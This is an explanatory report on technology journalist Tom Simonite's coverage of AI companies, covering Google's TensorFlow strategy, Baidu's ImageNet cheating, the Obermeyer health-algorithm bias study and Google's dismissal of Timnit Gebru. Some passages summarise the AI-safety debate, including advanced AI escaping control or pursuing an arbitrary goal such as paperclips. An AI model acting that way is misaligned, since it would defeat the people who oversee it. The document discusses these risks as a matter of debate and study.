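# Tom Simonite's AI journalism: corporate power and accountability

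## Simonite's career and his reporting on AI companies before 2017

Tom Simonite is a technology journalist and editor who reported on artificial intelligence (AI) for MIT Technology Review and then WIRED, and later edited technology coverage at WIRED and The Washington Post. He covered the field while a few large companies, notably Google, were committing large amounts of money and staff to it. His articles therefore bear on how far reporters held those companies to account, and when they started.

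Simonite comes from Wantage, a small town in England. He earned a degree in natural sciences at Cambridge and a master's in science communication at Imperial College London, then spent five years writing and editing technology news at New Scientist. By 2013 he was senior editor for information technology at MIT Technology Review, according to EmTech MIT's *Tom Simonite* (2013), a speaker page for the magazine's conference. He later became the magazine's San Francisco bureau chief. He joined WIRED in June 2017 as a senior writer on AI and switched to editing business stories there in July 2022, as Roush (2022) reported in *Simonite moves to editing role at Wired*.

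Talking Biz News published the Post's announcement of his hiring, which mentions among his WIRED work the inside story of how the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google. According to 1619 Education's speaker profile, *Tom Simonite*, he edits the Post's technology coverage from San Francisco. Neither is dated, so they show that he took the job but not that he still holds it in late 2026.

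Four concerns recur in Simonite's work. The first is the concentration of AI research in a few large companies, which hold much of the data, computing power, research talent and funding. The second is what an in-house ethics team can achieve when the company that pays its members is also the one whose social harms they study. The third covers both algorithmic bias, where a computer system gives systematically worse results for some groups of people than for others, and systems that are simply unreliable. The fourth is the gap between what companies said AI could do and what it did.

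The AI-ethics camp consists of researchers and advocates who prioritize AI's present harms, such as discrimination and corporate power. The chapter headings of the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017) are fairly representative of its concerns, covering automation and inequality at work, the sources of bias, the field's own lack of diversity, and "corporate and government entanglements". The label fits imperfectly. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the institute, argued on a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Town Hall* that calling these problems "ethical" turns them into afterthoughts, and that the trouble lies in concentrated power and the companies' business models.

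The AI-safety camp gives priority to the risk that advanced AI causes catastrophe or escapes control. Its best-known early text is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation in this camp, credits Bostrom in *From the New Yorker*, its note on a magazine profile, with also introducing the term "existential risk", a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The two camps overlap more than their definitions suggest. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute, complained on the same panel as Whittaker that drug companies must test their products for safety before release but AI companies need not. His example was a present-day harm, AI girlfriends for children.

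### Google's software and Google's strategy

Simonite wrote constantly about powerful companies before he joined WIRED. Whether corporate power was already one of his themes depends on whether one counts all of that coverage or only accountability reporting, which establishes who is responsible for a harm or decision and tests their account of it.

Two articles on Google from Simonite's last weeks at the magazine are a good test of how he covered corporate power, because both plainly involved it. In MIT Technology Review's *Google Stakes Its Future on a Piece of Software* (2017), he explained how Google's business stood to gain from giving away TensorFlow, its tool for building machine-learning software (programs that learn from examples), though he wrote that the giveaway could look altruistic, or "possibly plain dumb". Programmers who learn the free tool can run what they build anywhere,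 but it moves most easily to Google's cloud, the computing power that Google rents out. Companies taking up AI were about to spend heavily on rented computing, and Google was a distant third behind Amazon and Microsoft in a market worth roughly $40 billion. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had said that April that she expected it to be first within five years.

Everyone Simonite quoted thought well of the plan. Jeff Dean, who led TensorFlow's design, told him that usage was "significant" and accelerating, but the article gives no figures that would let a reader check this. S. Somasegar, a venture investor who had once run Microsoft's developer division, called it a "fantastic strategy". Reza Zadeh, who taught at Stanford, had rebuilt his startup's image-recognition software around TensorFlow after starting with a competing tool, Caffe. Michael Guerzhoy taught it in the introductory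 machine-learning course at the University of Toronto, where students now did in days what had once taken him months. Not all of these people worked for Google, and Zadeh's opinion carries some weight because he had gone to the trouble of switching. But nobody in the article asks whether it is good for one company to supply the tool on which a leading university trains its students, and then to sell the computing on which their work runs best. Whittaker later complained about much the same arrangement, a "monoculture" that rests on a few companies' data and infrastructure. Simonite described the mechanism correctly but treated it as a business story. The occasion also encouraged this, since the article accompanied the magazine's list of the 50 Smartest Companies, on which Google's parent, Alphabet, ranked fifth.

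Six weeks earlier Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had presented the AutoML project at the company's developer conference. Simonite covered it in MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Deep learning, the technique behind modern speech and image recognition, passes data through layers of mathematics, and someone has to decide how to arrange the layers. "We do it by intuition," the Google researcher Quoc Le told him. Le and a colleague, Barret Zoph, used a machine-learning system to decide instead. Such a system proposes an arrangement, a computer trains and scores a network of that design, and the score guides the next proposal. The resulting designs rivalled the best human ones on an image task and beat them on a language task. Pichai argued that this would ease the shortage of experts and let many more developers use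 machine learning.

Simonite identified Google's commercial motive, which was again to win cloud customers. He also reported that the experiments had tied up 800 graphics processors for several weeks, and noted that few companies could afford such a power bill for speculative research. With that remark he came close to the theme of concentration in AI research, since a method for spreading expertise had come from a laboratory with resources that few rivals could match. However, he quoted only Pichai, Le and Zoph, and no one from outside Google. The work was also not entirely new. In January, MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Learns to Make AI Software* (2017) had described a Google experiment of this kind on language software, and the news in May was largely that the chief executive had taken it up.

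### A chatbot with people inside

Simonite's story about Facebook from the same spring is sharper. MIT Technology Review published it on 14 April 2017, with a summary that presented the company's project as an illustration of "the current limitations of artificial intelligence". The details that follow come second-hand from Big Medium's *Facebook's Perfect, Impossible Chatbot*, a designer's commentary on the article.

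Facebook had offered an assistant named M to a few thousand users of its Messenger service in 2015. M could handle almost any request. Algorithms tried to interpret each message, and when they failed, a human worker took over without the user seeing the change. Facebook could not afford to do this for all 1.2 billion people on Messenger, so it hoped to use the workers' answers to train the algorithms, which would gradually replace the workers. Progress had been slow. Laurent Landowski, who led the project, told Simonite that the team sometimes spoke of three years or five, "but maybe it's 10 years or more".

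Facebook declined to say how many people did this work or to let anyone try M, either of which would have shown how much of M's skill was software. The article reported both refusals. Of his signed pieces on AI companies from that spring, it comes closest to accountability reporting, though it concerns capability more than power. Big Medium's writer responded to it quite differently, admiring the design and recommending the use of people to do the software's future work as a cheap way to find out what users want.

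The year before, Simonite had profiled DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, in the month when its program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. The profile opens in a drab simulated corridor, in a passage that Guess quoted on the trade site Dataversity. There, the laboratory's leader, Demis Hassabis, hoped to lay the foundations for software able to solve "humanity's biggest problems". Simonite contrasted the dingy surroundings with the size of the goal, and wrote that Hassabis's level-headed manner could mask the audacity of his ideas. This gave the profile some distance from its subject, but it still presented the founder's ambition on his own terms and treated the 200 or so scientists working for one company as a measure of the project's seriousness.

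### Baidu and the test server

The clearest case of a company misbehaving in AI research in those years involved Baidu, the Chinese search company. MIT Technology Review, where Simonite worked, covered it in June 2015 in "Why and How Baidu Cheated an Artificial Intelligence Test". Excerpts on other sites credit the magazine but no author, so this report treats the article as evidence of the magazine's coverage, not of Simonite's own reporting.

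The test was the ImageNet challenge, in which programs sort 100,000 images into 1,000 categories. Researchers build a program on one set of images (the training data), adjust it on a second (the validation data), and send its answers on a third to a server that returns a score. They never see the right answers for the third set, and the rules allowed each team two submissions a week. Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) recounts that in mid-May 2015 Baidu claimed a record low error rate of 4.58 percent. Google's best, from March, was 4.82 percent, according to the magazine article quoted in the forum post *Baidu cheats in an AI contest*, so the two results differed by 240 images out of 100,000.

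On 2 June 2015, the organisers reported that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March (ImageNet, 2015). Two submissions a week over the whole period would have come to about 48.

The organisers described two ways that extra submissions can improve a score. The simpler is selection. Scores on a finite set of images depend partly on luck, so a team that submits many nearly identical programs and reports the best result is partly reporting its luck. If a program's true error rate is 4.7 percent, its measured rate on 100,000 images varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.047 × 0.953 / 100,000), or about 0.07 percentage points. If 200 equally good programs made their mistakes independently, the lowest measured error rate would be, on average, about 0.18 points below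 the true rate. The margin over Google was 0.24 points. Variants of one program share most of their mistakes, so the real gain from luck would have been smaller.

The other route is slower, and its effect is harder to bound. The team learns something about the hidden images from each score. If a change of method lowers the error on the test server, the team keeps it and builds on it. Over many rounds, the program comes to fit the peculiarities of those images, and the score no longer measures how well it would do on new ones. This is why the organisers worried about Baidu's future entries as well as the published figure. On 22 May they told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked it not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. Engadget and others called this a ban, though the organisers said they had "requested" it.

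Ren Wu, who led the Baidu team, apologised for a "mistake" in exceeding the weekly limit. His message mentioned about 200 submissions but not the 30 accounts, which are much harder to explain as an oversight. Baidu later dismissed him. MIT Technology Review had called the affair machine learning's "first cheating scandal". In The Conversation's *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence objected to treating a scientific benchmark as an athletic contest. HotHardware's *Baidu Fesses Up To Cheating In Global Supercomputer Competition* even reported that Baidu had won the competition, when the figure came from a research paper. Lawrence had a point about the science, but companies were already using the scores to compete. The magazine article, in a passage that Inverse's *Chinese Software Giant Baidu Cheats Its Way Past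 Google on AI Test* quoted, described a handful of academic tests as the "currency" in which corporate laboratories measured themselves against their rivals and advertised their successes. It also reported that some experts thought the margins had become too small to mean much, a criticism that applies to all the competing companies, including Google.

### How far corporate power was a theme

A month after the Baidu affair, MIT Technology Review published an accountability report on Google, *Probing the Dark Side of Google's Ad-Targeting System* (2015), which the AI Incident Database reproduces without a byline. The article covered AdFisher, a tool built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the International Computer Science Institute. AdFisher runs hundreds or thousands of automated browsers with different histories and compares the ads they receive. Browsers that Google took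 for male job seekers received a pair of ads for high-paying executive jobs much more often than equivalent browsers it took for female job seekers. Browsers that visited sites about substance abuse received ads for rehabilitation, but the page where Google lets users see their inferred interests did not change.

Unlike the two signed Google pieces, the article includes an outside test of the company's system, a reply from a Google spokeswoman, and comment from an independent expert, Roxana Geambasu of Columbia University, who warned that the examples could be rare exceptions. It does not identify the cause of the pattern. The researchers wrote in Carnegie Mellon University's *Discrimination and Opacity in Online Behavioral Advertising* that they could not tell whether Google, the advertisers or something else had produced it.

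On his MIT Technology Review author page, *Tom Simonite*, he described his job as leading coverage of "new ideas from Silicon Valley". The magazine's list of his last ten pieces, from May and June 2017, fits that description. Seven present a company's product, plan or executive, among them the heads of Nvidia and Fetch Robotics and the president of Baidu, two years after the ImageNet affair. The only one filed under technology policy is a hopeful piece about online surveys and democracy. None of the ten appears to be about harm, though headlines and one-line summaries are weak evidence of what an article contains. On this record, he was mainly a technology and business reporter who explained companies' motives well but seldom asked who might lose by them.

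Both of the later camps appear in his work from these years, addressing their warnings to the companies. He interviewed Bostrom in 2015, and according to the magazine's summary, which Siegel (2015) reproduced in *Oxford Prof. Nick Bostrom wants companies like Google and Facebook to help*, Bostrom said the leading companies were paying attention. Two years later, in *Tech giants grapple with the ethical concerns raised by the AI boom*, Simonite covered a discussion of fairness and ethics at the magazine's conference, where Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research spoke of an "ethical imperative" to harness AI. Simonite wrote that companies at the front of the field were starting to talk openly about such problems. He opened the article with the line that with great power comes great responsibility, referring to the power of the technology.

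## Market power, biased systems and Musk's warnings, 2017 to 2020

In July 2017, the month after Simonite moved to WIRED, Elon Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI threatened humanity's existence and asked for strict regulation in advance. It seems to have been his first call for such rules, as Hagemann (2017) noted in *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. A news story soon took issue with Musk. A press page of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) gives its headline, *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems*, and shows that it quoted Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington.

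The story appears to be one of Simonite's first for WIRED, but the page lists no author or date, and editors write the headlines at most publications. Calo made the argument himself in an essay that year, which is a safer source for it.

### The distraction argument

Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, did not think that AI threatened humanity's existence in the foreseeable future. He thought the best reason not to dwell on an AI apocalypse was that disproportionate attention to it could distract policymakers from AI's immediate harms and discourage investment in research on its present social effects. The argument holds only if the risk is small or remote and attention to it reduces attention to problems such as bias, privacy or jobs.

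For the first premise, Calo relied on how limited AI was in 2017. He wrote that nothing in the research literature pointed the way to modelling the whole intelligence of even a lower mammal. He also saw no reason why a superintelligent machine would want to dominate anyone. He took more seriously the idea that a machine might destroy humanity by accident while pursuing some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. But he doubted that a machine would be both primitive enough to fix on one assigned goal and advanced enough to outwit everybody on Earth. He worried more about people using AI maliciously, though he thought this was unlikely to lead to extinction.

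Calo also questioned who was issuing the warnings. In August 2017, after Musk had tweeted that AI posed "vastly more risk" than North Korea, The Irish Times (2017) quoted a version of the essay in which Calo said the claims came almost exclusively from people with "no formal training in the field". The published version is milder: it attributes the criticism to others, refers to work experience instead of training, and names the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in a footnote as one of a handful of AI experts who shared Musk's worry. Calo also acknowledged that he had no formal training in AI. The revision was wise, because a warning is no less likely to be true when it comes from a physicist or a philosopher.

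The AI-safety camp disputes both premises. Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that skill at achieving goals does not determine what the goals are, so a very capable system could still pursue something worthless. Calo called this combination unlikely but did not explain why greater ability should bring better goals. On the second premise, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that concern about one danger from AI usually accompanies concern about the others.

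Calo conceded that if there is any risk to humanity, some thought and debate is worthwhile. Six years later, people were still arguing about how much. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly defence of taking the risk seriously, answers a 2023 editorial in which Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

The second premise is partly testable. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read the same number about its present harms or its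 benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only their content would differ between groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In both the first and third studies, the catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

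The results on present harms were less clear. In the second study, the catastrophic headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This was consistent with the distraction argument, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051) after correction for multiple hypotheses. The third study was larger, and each participant rated every kind of outcome instead of one. In that study, the rating rose by 0.11 points, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.45. These figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in the second study is unlikely. In the first study, the catastrophic headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause present harms, which was consistent with the LessWrong essay, but that effect weakened in the third.

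People in all three studies thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe. The paper's title is still a little too strong for its mixed results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that fear of extinction drives out a reader's other worries. Calo, however, was writing about policymakers and research money. Survey respondents can raise one rating without lowering another, but a legislative committee has limited time, so an afternoon on extinction leaves less for biased software. Newspapers have similar limits, but the experiments could not test whether stories about Musk displace other stories, because each participant who read headlines saw a fixed set of five.

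It is also unclear how much attention the warnings attract. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for advocacy organisations, which want to know which messages succeed but also have a stake in the debate's outcome.

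### Data, computing power and people

Calo's essay also discusses the concentration of AI research, which Simonite had touched on when he reported how much computing power Google's AutoML experiments needed. Calo judged that as few as seven companies seemed to have capabilities far beyond any other institution's: Google, Facebook, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Baidu.

Calo's explanation starts with data. A company that lacks data can collect it, buy it, or make do with free material such as works in the public domain. Collecting and buying are mostly open to large organisations, and free material can carry old prejudices into the system. The companies with the most data can therefore tackle the hardest problems. This gives researchers who want to work on those problems a reason to leave universities for the companies, which also own the computers. Their departure leaves fewer people outside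 the companies who can do the research or check it. Successful products also attract more users, who supply more data. As a result, Calo expected the uses of machine learning to shift towards the goals of profit-driven companies.

He also noticed that companies can cite their customers' privacy as a reason not to share data, so a principle meant to protect individuals also protects the companies' lead. He did not want to sacrifice privacy to fix this, so he pointed to techniques such as differential privacy and federated training, which aim to let more people learn from data with less harm to the individuals in it.

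This cycle turned out to be less closed than it looked. Calo mentioned OpenAI, then a non-profit, in a footnote as an effort to "democratize" AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not on his list, now make models that match or beat Google's. But Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google did the same with Anthropic, so the newcomers relied largely on money and computing power from companies on the list.

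Researchers who stay in universities may depend on the companies too. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) examined the funding of tenure-track computer scientists at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Using the researchers' websites and CVs, they looked for awards or grants from any of 14 large technology companies, among which they counted OpenAI. Of the faculty who had published at least one paper on AI's ethics or social effects between January 2015 and April 2020, and whose funding could be established, 58 percent had at some point received money directly from one of the companies.

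That is 19 of 33 people. The Abdallas could not tell whether another 16 had such funding, so the share among all 49 lies between 39 percent, if none of the 16 did, and 71 percent, if all of them did. They wrote that "a majority (58%)" of AI ethics faculty were looking to these companies for money, which is plausible, but the data cannot establish it. The share among all AI researchers in the same departments was also 58 percent (48 of 83). The companies were evidently paying for AI research in general, and the figures do not suggest that they sought out its critics.

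A wider measure, which also counts doctoral funding and any past job, including internships, gives 32 of 33, or 97 percent. The 33 are not a fair sample, because one known tie was enough to count someone as a "yes", while a "no" required complete information about every type of tie. It is safer to say that at least 32 of the 49 had some financial tie.

The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, the tobacco industry's covert effort to recruit scientists. The Abdallas identified four reasons tobacco companies had funded universities: to look responsible, to influence the universities' events and decisions, to steer individual scientists' questions, and to find sympathetic academics they could use. They then looked for parallels in the technology industry, some of which are substantial. For example, at least one of Google, Microsoft and Facebook had sponsored the main academic conference on fairness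 in computing every year since it began. Google had itself dismissed research by the Campaign for Accountability on the grounds that Oracle, a Google rival, paid for it, the same reasoning the Abdallas applied to Google.

The Abdallas acknowledged several limits to the comparison. Litigation exposed what tobacco companies intended, but no comparable documents exist for technology companies, so the Abdallas did not claim that the influence was deliberate. Most people also think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the damage from an algorithm is harder to trace than a death from smoking. The Abdallas admitted choosing tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes, because colleagues who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway them. The choice may have been effective, but a gut reaction does not show that funding changed anyone's findings. That would require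 comparing the work of funded and unfunded researchers on the same questions, which the study did not attempt. Calo's own position illustrates the difficulty, since he disclosed Microsoft among his laboratory's funders in an essay that recommended scepticism towards the industry's ethical codes.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Simonite covered algorithmic bias in the WIRED story "Senators Protest a Health Algorithm Biased Against Black People". The senators, Cory Booker and Ron Wyden, had written in December 2019 to the Federal Trade Commission and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid about discrimination by decision-making software in health care. They also wrote to ask large health companies how they guarded against it.

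The study behind the protest, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, had come out that October. It examined a commercial program that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* identifies the seller as Optum, which belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth Group. The program gave each patient a risk score, and those with the highest scores could get closer attention before they became seriously ill.

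The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, so about 12 percent were Black. Of the patients the program selected for help, 17.7 percent were Black. Someone who compared only these two percentages would have concluded that the program slightly favoured Black patients.

Obermeyer's team compared patients who had the same score. At very high scores, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same priority. The team calculated that 46.5 percent of those receiving extra help would have been Black if the program had treated equally sick people equally.

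The fault arose because the program's designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need but trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) cites a figure from this line of research showing that health systems spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. If two patients have the same illnesses but one has had less treatment because she found it harder to get, an accurate forecast of spending will be lower for her, and the program will rank her as healthier. If she falls below the cut-off, she also misses the extra care.

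The program would have passed two obvious tests of fairness. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, it used no information about race and predicted costs accurately for every group. Neither test helps when a program predicts the wrong quantity. Unequal access to care explains why the costs differed, but somebody still chose cost as the target. Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost summarizes need efficiently, appears in many data sets and can be used without any cleaning. This kind of convenience probably causes bias more often than prejudice among programmers does.

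Responsibility was harder to settle. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the program as having broken no regulator's rule. New York's financial and health regulators evidently thought it might have, because they opened an investigation and asked UnitedHealth to stop using it. The size of the problem elsewhere is also uncertain. Optum's software covered 100 million people, according to KFF Health News, but the researchers had studied one program at one academic medical centre and warned that their results might not apply to other installations, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes. The researchers later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate.

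The episode is weak evidence against the distraction argument, because two senators took up a present harm within about two months of its publication, when Musk's warnings were already famous. Lack of access is a more direct obstacle to finding such faults. Calo wrote in 2017 that owners of proprietary systems have too little incentive to open them to scrutiny. An outsider who saw only this program's scores could not have known how sick the patients were.

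### Which doubts have aged

Calo's 2017 estimate of AI's abilities is out of date. He cited what he called the mainstream view, that researchers were hundreds of years from understanding how to build a machine capable of intending harm, and quoted a computer scientist who thought that robots were about as smart as insects. As of late 2026, a single general-purpose model can write software, carry out tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. People may still doubt the risk of extinction, but they can no longer dismiss it on the grounds that there is no path to broad machine ability.

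People working in AI also worried about it, contrary to the claim that only outsiders did. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey published in 2018 in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. They also cite the May 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and chief executives called the risk of extinction a global priority. Critics had once said that the people issuing warnings did not understand AI, but the executives' signatures led them to say instead that such warnings suited the companies selling it.

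OpenAI had given an early example of a company warning about its own product. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language), but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November. GPT-2 was much weaker than its successors, and its text tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs. OpenAI's caution now looks excessive for that model but more reasonable as practice for releasing later ones. It also brought the company a good deal of publicity, so a reporter had grounds to question the motive even if the concern was sincere.

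Other doubts about language models apply even to capable ones. A model can write well and still repeat the prejudices in its training text, and only a rich company can afford to build the largest models. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper, over which Google and Timnit Gebru parted in December 2020, raised both concerns, among others.

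## Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru and the limits of in-house ethics teams, 2020 to 2022

Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru was best known for a 2018 study that found facial recognition software had error rates as high as 35 percent for dark-skinned women but made almost no mistakes with white men, according to Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. The newsletter post also reproduces the two main documents in her dispute with the company. In November 2020 Google told her to withdraw a paper about large language models, and within about two weeks she had lost her job.

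### What the paper argued

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), University of Washington linguist Emily Bender, Gebru and colleagues reviewed existing research and asked whether language models had become too big. The title compares a program that predicts probable words to a parrot, which repeats speech without meaning anything by it.

The paper first discussed energy use. One study it cited had estimated that training a translation model, including an automated search for the best design, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Google's AutoML project relied on the same kind of search. Ordinary training releases far less. Kahn (2020), in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, gave an estimate of 1,438 pounds for BERT, Google's own language model, which is less than a four-hundredth as much. The paper also mentioned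 these lower emissions, as the equivalent of a flight across America. It also argued that the people who suffer most from a warming climate gain least from the models. Floods had hit 800,000 people in Sudan, but nobody was building comparable systems for Sudanese Arabic.

The paper's argument that a huge collection of text can still be unrepresentative has held up better. OpenAI had gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Filtering narrowed such collections further. Engineers preparing the text for one Google model discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex, and so lost material written by and for gay and transgender people. Nobody could say exactly what remained, because the collections were too large to document afterwards. The paper therefore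 recommended budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as that budget could cover, which, taken literally, would have stopped most of the models' growth.

Bender and her co-authors also suspected that researchers were wasting effort on bigger models, and asked whether these were bringing anyone closer to machines that understand language. They argued that a language model learns only the form of language, not its meaning, so a high score on a test of understanding may come from spurious clues in the test. Their suspicion now looks mistaken because, whatever one means by understanding, systems developed from these models can prove theorems, and the money spent on enlarging them did not lead to a dead end.

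### The order to withdraw it

By Gebru's account, she told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Over two months, the PR and policy staff sent her only requests for updates. She then got about two and a half hours' notice of a meeting, where her manager's manager told her to retract the paper by 27 November. When she asked what was wrong with it, she learned that her manager could read her a "privileged and confidential" document, but that she could not know who had written it. She wrote a detailed response and was again told to retract the paper.

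Jeff Dean, who had led TensorFlow's design and now ran Google's AI research, wrote in an email to staff that Google required two weeks to review a paper. He said it had received this one a day before the deadline, and the team had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. According to Dean, the reviewers then found that the paper ignored too much relevant research. He said it discussed the environmental cost of large models but not later work that made them much more efficient, and raised the problem of bias but not recent methods for reducing it.

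The two accounts of the timing can both be true, since telling the PR department that a paper is coming is different from submitting it for review. But Dean did not say who at Google had approved the submission, and the rule he described may have been enforced less strictly in practice. William Fitzgerald, who had reviewed papers for Google's PR team, called Dean's explanation a lie. He wrote that the team often failed to read papers in time and never punished anyone for skipping the process, as Newser's *Google CEO's Apology Doesn't Cut It* reported.

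Dean's scientific objections were reasonable for a reviewer to make, but nobody can test them against the published paper, because its authors were still revising it after Gebru had left Google. It cites web pages that they consulted in January 2021. The published version discusses smaller models and energy efficiency, but the revisions may have filled the gaps that Dean complained of. The draft had 128 references, which MIT Technology Review thought notably many, but that number does not show whether Dean was right, because a long list can still omit the studies that count against an argument.

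It is harder for Google to explain why it demanded a withdrawal. Dean acknowledged that papers often need changes during internal review, and a few added paragraphs could have fixed the faults he described. Gebru had asked what she could change. The conference to which the team had submitted the paper published it the following March under four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In her slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) named Mitchell, along with three collaborators who are not on the published list.

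### Fired, or resignation accepted

Gebru then set out her conditions for staying. According to Dean, these included being told the name of everyone he and a colleague had consulted and the exact feedback. The Next Web (2020) reported that she acknowledged setting conditions and offering to "work on a last date" if Google refused them, but she denied having resigned. Fortune (2020) reported that she told Bloomberg she would have left after a transition period.

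Meanwhile Gebru had emailed an internal list for women at Google's AI research division and their allies. She told them to stop writing documents about diversity because "there is zero accountability", and suggested that they consider what pressure could come from outside the company. Google rejected her conditions and accepted her resignation with immediate effect, citing this email as its reason for the haste. She posted the company's explanation that parts of the email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", and CJR's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020) quoted it.

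Gebru had offered to leave, as Dean said, but at a later date and only if Google refused her requests. Google chose the date, cut off her account and cited her conduct, which most people would call a dismissal. Mitchell's team settled on the word "resignated". The company had some grounds for complaint about Gebru's email, since few employers would want a manager to tell staff to stop taking part in a programme and seek outside pressure. But Dean's summary, that she had told hundreds of people to stop work on critical diversity programmes, was imprecise. Gebru's complaint was that the documents changed nothing because leaders faced no consequences for ignoring them.

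An open letter asked Google to explain the decision publicly and to commit to academic freedom. Fortune reported that more than 1,400 people had signed it by 4 December, including nearly 600 Google employees. Five days later Kahn put the figures at more than 5,300 and 2,200. Sundar Pichai promised an investigation. Gebru did not return, and Mitchell also lost her job within months.

### Simonite's account and its critic

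WIRED published Simonite's feature, "What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru", on 8 June 2021. Judging by its title, the feature investigated a decision that Google preferred not to discuss, which his 2017 articles on the company had not done. The following account of its sourcing is second-hand, from *Stochastic parrots*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. The post recommended the feature as long but worth reading. According to the post, the feature drew mainly on Gebru's and Mitchell's side, so there might be more to say.

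He qualified this with "apparently" because he was judging from the finished article. If he was right, Google's choices were probably part of the reason. In December it had declined to comment on the departure and referred reporters to Dean's email, and it kept the reviewers' names secret even from the paper's authors. A reporter can hardly balance a story with people the company will not identify, but he can present the company's written case fairly, and Dean's email had been public for six months.

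The criticism matters more for the motives of the people who ordered the paper's withdrawal than for the events themselves. Both sides agreed that Google asked for the withdrawal, that Gebru set conditions and that the company rejected them, so those events do not depend on her word. But an account that relied mostly on the two women who lost their jobs would need some evidence from inside Google's management to establish the motives.

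The blogger found the paper so bland that he could not see how its publication would have harmed Google. Much of it was already familiar. Kahn pointed out that the Allen Institute for AI had published research on racist language from GPT-2, and that OpenAI had discussed bias and environmental impact in its own paper on GPT-3, which was then its only commercial product. But Google had a commercial interest in large language models. It used BERT in its search engine and had optimised it for processors that customers could rent only from Google's cloud, much as it had used TensorFlow to attract customers. A recommendation to limit the size of such models therefore mattered more to Google than to a linguist. Neither of the published emails shows that this motivated the decision. Kahn suggested that large corporations dislike paying people to criticise their technology in public.

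### Who decides inside a company

Gebru's case concerns one paper at one company. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on the more ordinary obstacles ethics teams face. The researchers interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former members of ethics teams at technology and consulting firms. They included four people who worked on machine learning without ethics duties, to learn how such colleagues saw the ethics staff. One of the study's four authors worked at Google.

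The ethics staff mostly described their colleagues as friendly, but they had difficulty because product managers controlled the time and money. Testing a system for fairness takes staff and sometimes new data, and when nobody had budgeted for it, the ethics staff had to ask the product team to pay. Senior managers set launch dates, and suggestions that threatened those dates tended to meet resistance. One former employee at a large company remembered "this pressure to get this thing out" rather than hostility to her suggestions.

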